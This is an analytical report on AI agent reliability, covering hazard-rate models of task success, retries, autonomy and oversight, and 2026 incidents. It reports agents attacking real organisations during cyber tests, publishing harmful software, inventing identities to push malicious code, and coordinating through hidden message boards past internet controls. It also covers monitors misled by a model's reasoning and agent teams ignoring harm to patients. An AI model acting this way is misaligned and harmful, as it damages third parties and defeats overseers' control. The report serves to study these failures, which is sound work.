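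In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the new analysis in February 2026 and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The models' k values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the distance covered doubles. At k = 0.37, it falls by 35%, and the curve predicts a 22% success rate for humans at 12 hours, close to what METR observed.

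Two agents with the same 50% horizon can have different success rates on shorter and longer tasks. Suppose an agent completes a task of length t with probability S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k), where T is its 50% horizon and k determines how the hazard changes over time. If T is 16 hours and the hazard is constant (k = 1), the agent has a 99% success rate on tasks of about 14 minutes. If k is 0.7, so that the hazard falls as the task goes on, that length is only about 2 minutes. On a 32-hour task, however, the constant-hazard agent succeeds 25% of the time, while the agent with k = 0.7 succeeds 32% of the time.

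| For a 50% horizon of 16 hours | k = 1 (constant) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 (typical AI fit) | k = 0.37 (human fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 seconds | under 1 second |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 96% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 32% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard gives higher success rates on very long tasks and lower success rates on short ones than a constant hazard does. It also makes high reliability harder to reach. With k = 0.6, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about 46, rather than by ten as under a constant hazard.

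A hazard that falls during a task is different from a hazard that is lower overall. Ord notes that as AI models improved, λ fell but k changed little. Newer models were less likely to fail at every point in a task, but their hazard didn't fall any faster as the task went on. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because it had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower k, closer to that of humans, would have explained this, but its fitted k was similar to that of other AI models, while its fitted λ was similar to that of humans.

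Agents that take on longer tasks need a lower error rate per step, much as large, long-lived animals need a lower cancer risk per cell. Whales have far more cells than people and can live longer, yet they don't get cancer far more often, as they would if every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous each year. This is known as Peto's paradox, and it is probably explained by large, long-lived animals having evolved better ways of preventing or correcting cellular errors. Because the paradox concerns differences between species rather than changes during one animal's life, it is a better analogy for the improvement in λ between generations of models than for k.

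### The uncertainty at high reliability

METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit the existing results about equally well. Ord reports that the logistic did slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested each curve on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the Weibull and most versions of the logistic did similarly well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, so the data barely support estimating a separate slope for each.

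The two curves give different time horizons when the required success rate is very high. The next table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, with k = 0.6 and β set to 0.83 so that the curves have the same slope at the 50% point. Their 20% and 80% horizons differ by less than a quarter, but the gap is wider at very high success rates.

| Required success rate | Horizon, logistic curve | Horizon, Weibull curve | Ratio |
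|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds | 1 second | 13 |
| 99.99% | 0.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 39 |

The ratios also depend on how closely the curves agree in the middle. Ord gives a ratio of 20 at 99% and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. Choosing the logistic wouldn't justify assuming a constant hazard, because with β below 1 it also implies a hazard that falls throughout the task.

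Settling the question would take many short tasks, because failures on them would be rare under all three curves. An agent attempting 1,000 independent one-minute tasks would fail on average about 0.7 times under a constant hazard, 3 times under the logistic and 11 times under the Weibull. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

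Results on even the existing short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. One of METR's alternative curves assumes that an agent fails at least 0.5% of the time however easy the task is. If that is right, the agent has no 99.9% horizon.

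### Does the hazard really fall within a run?

METR's analysis records whether an agent completed each task, but not when a failed run went wrong. The hazard curve therefore comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, but these may need different skills, and longer tasks are often harder at every stage.

A mixture of tasks can also produce a falling hazard when no single task has one, as Ord pointed out in his original paper. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half have a half-life of 4 hours and half have a half-life of 64 hours. The overall success rate is 50% at about 12 hours. At 24 hours it is 39%, well above the 25% that a single constant hazard would give, because almost all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The same could be true of the human results, which combine people of different ability.

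METR describes a real example of such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures depended largely on the particular task, not only on how long the task was.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If success barely declines over the first half hour, a survival curve will place most of that period's failures in the first couple of minutes, whether or not they happened then.

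Errors in the task lengths may exaggerate the effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. These errors mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve and would lower the fitted k. METR's rough correction reduces the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers both figures very uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves.

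The falling hazard is therefore a good description of how success varies across tasks, but a weaker guide to what happens as a single run continues. A better test would record when the first unrecovered error occurs in each of many runs of the same long task. It would also need to count harmful actions separately, because METR's curves don't distinguish between a run that leaves the task unfinished and one that does damage.

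### Success on longer tasks at work

OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern outside benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company estimated how often agents completed research tasks its staff had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
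| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the longer tasks were on average twice as long, a constant hazard would predict success rates of 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were much higher, corresponding to k of about 0.47 and 0.44. However, researchers may delegate a long task only when it looks suitable for an agent. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so better delegation may explain part of the improvement.

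These success rates are far below what benchmark horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. A Weibull curve through the two October success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 3 and 6 hours, gives a similar horizon of about 10 minutes.

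Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messier ones. But some delegated research tasks may have no solution, in which case the success rate understates what the agents can do. The benchmark figure in the comparison also comes from a conversion, not from tests on METR's tasks.

### Checking and retrying

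Failures compound only if they persist. An agent that notices a failed step and retries it successfully can continue as if the step had worked the first time.

Suppose each step fails 1% of the time, a check catches 90% of failures, and the agent retries once after each caught failure. Undetected failures then affect 0.1% of steps and failed retries another 0.009%, so the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If half the failures have a lasting cause, such as a misread instruction, retrying those steps fails again and the chance rises to only 57%. If all of them do, it stays at 37%.

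Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well agents recover from simple faults. They made the agents' software tools return errors 20% of the time, simulating failed connections, rejected logins and similar problems. If agents could not recover from these errors, only 11% of runs would get through ten tool calls. In the experiment, most models did almost as well with the faults as without them.

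Such faults are the easiest to recover from, because the tool reports an error and the agent can try again or use another route. A wrong answer comes with no error message, so the agent has to recognise the failure itself to know when to retry. In the same study, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan asked agents after each task how confident they were. On one of the study's two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

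Repeating a whole task has the same limits. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. If the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and has an independent 50% chance per attempt on the rest, its average success rate is still 50%, but three attempts give only a 62.5% average chance of at least one success. Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, and it cannot restore data that the first attempt deleted.

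### How consistent agents are

The tool-fault experiment was part of a wider comparison of accuracy and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

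Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Further tests reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and their data, or introduced the faults described above. From the results, the researchers calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results
- robustness, or whether performance survives changes in conditions
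- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the breaches are

Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of model releases, but the combined reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly. The improvement was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Agents handled technical faults well but often did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Larger models were generally more robust and gave better estimates of their own confidence, but smaller models were often just as consistent or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

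Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%. The published formula divides the variation between a task's five runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate. When every run either passes or fails, a task gets the full score if all five results agree and the same low score if they don't, whether the split is four to one or three to two. The measure is therefore close to the share of tasks on which all five runs agree. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every run would get five matching results on only 59% of tasks, so it could score low without behaving erratically.

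The sampling settings also differed between models. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't offer this control, so they ran on default settings. Some of the variation in the newer models may therefore come from random sampling, which was turned off for the older ones.

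The results are more informative about variation between runs than about task length. On GAIA's harder tasks, most models used time and computation less predictably, and newer Claude models took noticeably more actions. But as difficulty increased, outcomes became more consistent for some models and less consistent for others, and robustness had no clear relationship with difficulty.

Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their results, under which agents would become perfectly reliable within three years.

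## How autonomy changes the frequency and severity of failures

An agent's autonomy depends on its permissions and supervision as well as how long it works. All three affect how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows, so two copies of the same model can carry very different risks.

### What autonomy changes

Autonomy consists of four conditions that developers and users can set separately: what actions the agent can take, how long it runs between human checks, how likely a check is to lead to a correction, and how far any harm can spread and how easily it can be undone.

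The actions available to an agent limit what can go wrong. An agent that can only read a customer database may report a false figure, but it can't delete an account. If the agent can also edit records, some of its mistakes become dangerous, even if it makes mistakes no more often than before.

The time between checks mainly affects how long a failure lasts. Suppose a person looks at the agent's work every m steps and has a probability c of noticing a failure in progress. On average, a failure starts halfway between two checks, and every check that misses it lets it continue for another m steps. Its average length in steps is therefore:

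m × (1/c − 1/2)

If a perfect check runs every 20 steps, a failure lasts 10 steps on average. If the check runs every 200 steps and detects only half of the failures in progress, the average rises to 300 steps. Failures start equally often in both cases, but if every step of a failure does the same harm, the second arrangement causes 30 times as much harm.

Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. In 2026, a person saw a warning but misjudged it, and an agent tried to stop but had no working command for doing so.

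The severity of a failure depends on how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. A wrong price in a draft affects one document and can be corrected, but the same price emailed to a million customers can't be recalled. Frequent checks help little with irreversible actions, because the first step does all the harm. Requiring approval beforehand, or removing the system's ability to take the action, is more effective.

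### Missing constraints and available actions

Real deployments usually change several of these conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, used a simulation to vary three factors separately. They gave five models ordinary office and computer-administration jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. Each job had rules about what the agent could do, and a permitted way to finish. The three factors were:

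- weakened constraints: a summary replaced the agent's record of its work and left out what the rules forbade
- unsafe opportunity: partway through the job, a tool appeared that could carry out a forbidden action
- goal pressure: the instructions added urgency, such as an approaching release deadline

The researchers tested all eight combinations on six jobs, with five repetitions per model, for a total of 1,200 runs. They counted a loss of control only when an agent took an unauthorised action that changed the simulated environment, not when it considered such an action or the system blocked its attempt. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure, which gives 300 runs per row.

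| Constraints | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Intact | Yes | 9.3% | 6.5% to 13.2% |
| Missing | No | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Missing | Yes | 55% | 49.3% to 60.5% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't carry out a forbidden action that isn't available. When the forbidden action was available, removing the constraints raised the violation rate about sixfold, from 9.3% to 55%.

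The 9.3% is an average over six very different jobs, and the published breakdown implies that all 28 violations in that row came from one of them. That job was to recover a research file, and the forbidden action was contacting an outside service. It produced 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined missing constraints with an available action, so at least 28 violations must have happened with the constraints intact. Since 28 is also the total for the row, agents broke an intact rule in 28 of 50 runs of that job and in none of the 250 runs of the other five. The 95% interval covers only repetitions of the same six jobs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a new job would resemble the file recovery.

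Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the overall rate of violations from 14.5% to 17.7%. When the constraints were missing and the action was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%. The change varied across models, from a rise of 27 percentage points to a fall of 7. The models could always complete the task by permitted means, so these figures don't cover tasks with no legitimate solution.

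Ying and colleagues then repeated the riskiest combination in ten new jobs. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 92%. When the researchers restored the constraints and changed nothing else, no agent broke the rules in another 250 runs. The violation rate for these jobs is therefore below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, but the file-recovery job shows that agents can still break an intact rule.

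Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to lose its constraints. The record of a long task eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can read, so the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary, a step known as compaction. In four of the new jobs, agents committed violations in none of 100 runs when the summary kept the constraints and in 87 of 100 when it omitted them. These four jobs had the highest violation rates of the ten, so 87% overstates the risk in a typical job.

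If each compaction had a 1% chance of permanently dropping a particular rule, the rule would be missing in 18% of runs after 20 compactions. The hazard rate for violating the rule would then rise during a run, even though the hazard rate for failing at the task appears to fall.

Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the constraints, so they measured what agents do without them, not how often ordinary summaries remove them. If a summary dropped the relevant rule in 1 run in 1,000, and a forbidden action was available in a tenth of those runs, agents that took the action 55% of the time would commit one violation in about 18,000 runs.

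An agent that breaks a rule it has lost still violates what the operator requires, though one could argue that it is badly informed rather than out of control. The large differences between models also suggest that some are more cautious than others when they don't know whether they have permission.

An agent that has started to break a rule may also keep breaking it even when the rule is still in its record. Anthropic studied this using the transcript of a real incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a test. Researchers restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when the reminder came one turn earlier, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These replays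 cover one model and one incident, but they suggest that the time since the last human message matters even when the model can still read that message.

### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents usually made less safe choices than a single agent did, even though agents in a team can inspect each other's work. Each team consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

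In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. Even a perfect program would have missed half the cases if it stayed within budget, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

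The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability, or from how a team of the same model did on another task.

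Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, and statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

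That adjustment is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced which behaviours it labelled. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

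Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. With both, teams did as well as a single agent in the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind in the recommender task.

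The study tested only Claude models, and both programming tasks forced some compromise on safety or cost. In a further test on consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. The results are therefore better evidence of how teamwork can shift an agent's choices than of how often teams commit rare, severe failures.

### Agents that acted against real systems

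In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. The agents' task was to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents, covering six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error in a test environment built by a partner company left a connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it before the registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an unreleased research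 model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped after recognising that they were real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

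The seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, with no human messages. The harmful software reached all 15 systems in about an hour, so a daily check would have come too late to stop it from spreading.

AISI, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour.

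*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest incident, which took place at OpenAI. Agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. They got past the controls on internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of those tasks as any other.

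OpenAI had several chances to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and later rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Another team had seen message-board activity in late May, but OpenAI reports that the people leading the July response weren't aware of it or its significance. The company began stopping the runs on 19 July, after another alert.

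### Rates and denominators

The next table shows the Anthropic and AISI counts as rates, with 95% intervals. The intervals assume that runs are independent. They exclude a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or the chance of one at least as low is below 2.5%.

| Count | Out of | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 runs | 481 million Anthropic transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 171 million to 1 in 33 million |
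| 7 runs | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 640,000 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 Anthropic test runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 Anthropic test runs | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| 10 runs | 122 AISI test runs | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| 9 runs | 43 AISI test runs of Mythos 5 | 21% | 10% to 36% |

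For the six runs, the upper end of the interval is six times the lower end. Switching from the 141,006 test runs to the 481 million transcripts changes the rate by a factor of about 2,900. The choice of denominator therefore affects the rate much more than the statistical uncertainty from having so few events.

These denominators are all valid, but they measure different rates. The 481 million transcripts include many in which the model had no internet connection and no instruction to attack anything. Adding more of these would lower the rate without making any model safer. The total also includes the logs of subagents (agents that handle part of another agent's task), so a transcript isn't always a complete run. In the 141,006 runs, Claude could have obtained internet access, so they're closer to the situation of interest. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which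 the model couldn't reach its target but could reach the internet. If there had been 200 such runs, six attacks would be a rate of 3%.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. The four Opus 4.7 runs used the same exercise and mistook the same company for the target, so they had the same cause. Counting incidents instead of runs reduces the six events to three. Those three also happened in environments from the same partner and involved the same kind of error. If they count as a single event, the rate is 1 in 141,000, with an interval from 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000.

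AISI's runs were also linked, because later agents found and used messages, accounts and other material that one agent had left in public places. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.2% figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

Runs at OpenAI were even more closely linked. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is at most a few per cent of all the agents but 58% of those that used the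 board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% joined quickly. A formula that assumes independent failures would count hundreds of separate events, even though most of the agents were responding to the same messages.

The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier activity in training or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that any removal of information important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

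The incident counts are uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its wider scan could have missed others. The scan found all four known incidents, but this shows with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 47% of such cases. That calculation assumes any undiscovered incidents are as easy to detect as the known ones.

### Rates once the situation arises

Anthropic tested how models behave when the dangerous situation does arise, using a simulation in which the only way to complete the task was to go outside the permitted scope. The company reports the share of 150 runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. The share was 82% for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

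The 82% is nearly 20,000 times the rate of six in 141,006. The two figures are compatible because the first is conditional on the model meeting such a situation, while the second is a rate across all runs. Opus 4.7, for example, acted harmfully in 22% of simulated runs. If that rate applied to the real tests, its four attacks would imply that the same opportunity arose in only about 18 runs. The overall rate may therefore be low more because the models rarely met such situations than because they handled them well.

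An automated auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the simulated rates. In every harmful run, the model had also stated that the environment, or the people in it, weren't real. The environment was a simulation, so it's unclear how often the same model would go ahead against a real target. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages, although Anthropic cautions that even the precise ranking depends on how the auditor works.

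### Operational error or misalignment

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). It had told the models to attack, told them they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. A model that trusted these instructions could have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

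In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this view. It now attributes the behaviour partly to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

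The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real system increased how often it said the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

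Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it went on to access the company's systems 69% of the time. This rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator gave a direct instruction.

The research model's decision to stop was weak evidence of better behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

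Researchers replayed the same model from the moment it found that its target was gone, but changed its instructions to allow it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It abandoned the task within four turns in every replay. Autonomy, in the sense of having nobody to consult and no permitted way to give up, may therefore have contributed to the harm.

The two explanations are compatible because they concern different factors in the expression for expected harm. The configuration error created the dangerous situation, and the models' reasoning affected how likely they were to fail in it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But operational error can't explain everything, because AISI opened the internet connection on purpose and some of its agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions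 needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic searched its training runs but did not identify a single root cause. METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

### Disabled safeguards and ordinary use

Developers normally release models with filters that block cyberattacks, but testers often switch these off to measure what a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the filters were off in both Anthropic's own incidents and AISI's. OpenAI's agents also ran with reduced safeguards. The incident rates therefore don't account for the chance that a safeguard stops the failure, which would lower the risk in ordinary use.

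Anthropic later checked how its safeguards would have handled the first three incidents. The cyberattack filters on its released models would have blocked all of them. A more general filter, which reviews the actions of its coding agent, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when researchers hid the model's reasoning from it. The reasoning the model used to justify the attack also misled the monitor, so the model's failure and the monitor's failure were not independent.

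Anthropic's further tests suggest that the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises, which ordinary users rarely request. The company gave models software and data-engineering tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the limits of their test environment. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross those limits in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

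AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is outside the conditions of its test. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. To produce usable rates, those logs would also have to record how often agents encountered a blocked task, a missing rule or an open connection and did nothing wrong.

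## Why stronger optimisation can make rare errors common

Suppose a company has a model write N candidate answers to each query and delivers only the one that an automatic scorer ranks highest. This is best-of-N selection, one of the simplest ways to apply optimisation pressure. Suppose also that each candidate has an independent 0.1% chance of exploiting an error in the scorer, and that any candidate that does so outranks all those that don't. The delivered answer is then faulty whenever at least one candidate exploits the error, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

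| Candidates per query (N) | Chance that the delivered answer is faulty | Faulty answers among 1,000 delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 |

The formula is the same as for the chance of at least one failure in N runs, but selection raises the failure rate, whereas heavier use produces more failures at the same rate. If the company sent one unselected answer to each of 1,000 customers, about one customer would get a faulty answer. If it wrote 1,000 candidates for each customer and sent only the winner, about 632 customers would get a faulty answer.

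Choosing one output from N independent samples can raise a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure, from p to as much as 1 − (1 − p)^N. Testing the model without this selection step therefore gives the wrong failure rate, and forecasts that extrapolate from the worst queries in such tests have the same problem.

Selection also removes failures that the scorer detects. Suppose a further 10% of candidates contain an ordinary mistake, and the scorer always ranks these last. The total failure rate falls from about 10% with one candidate to 0.4% with three, then rises to 63% with 1,000. A developer who tested only up to three candidates would conclude that selection makes the system safer.

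Stronger optimisation can make rare errors common even when the proxy is highly correlated with the goal. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers to a prompt. The proxy is a weighted average of how acceptable the answer is (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%).

| Answer | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy score |
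|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between acceptability and the proxy is 0.88, because C is too rare to affect it much. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of four raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. With 19 or more candidates, average acceptability is lower than with no selection, and with 100 it is 0.47, because C is chosen 87% of the time.

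### Goodhart's law and its forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

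- regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, so the winners are partly good and partly lucky
- extremal: selection reaches unusual cases, where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the way people observed
- causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores
- adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the proxy

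Regressional Goodhart occurs with every imperfect proxy. Extremal Goodhart can arise because the proxy is a simplification that works only for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. It can also arise because conditions change at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

If there is only regressional error, the candidate with the highest score is usually still the best choice, though it will be worse than its score suggests. In the extremal case, it may be the worst choice, as in both examples above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up and typical outputs don't reveal the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score correlates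 with real quality early in a language model's training, but the proxy becomes unreliable on outputs unlike those it was built from.

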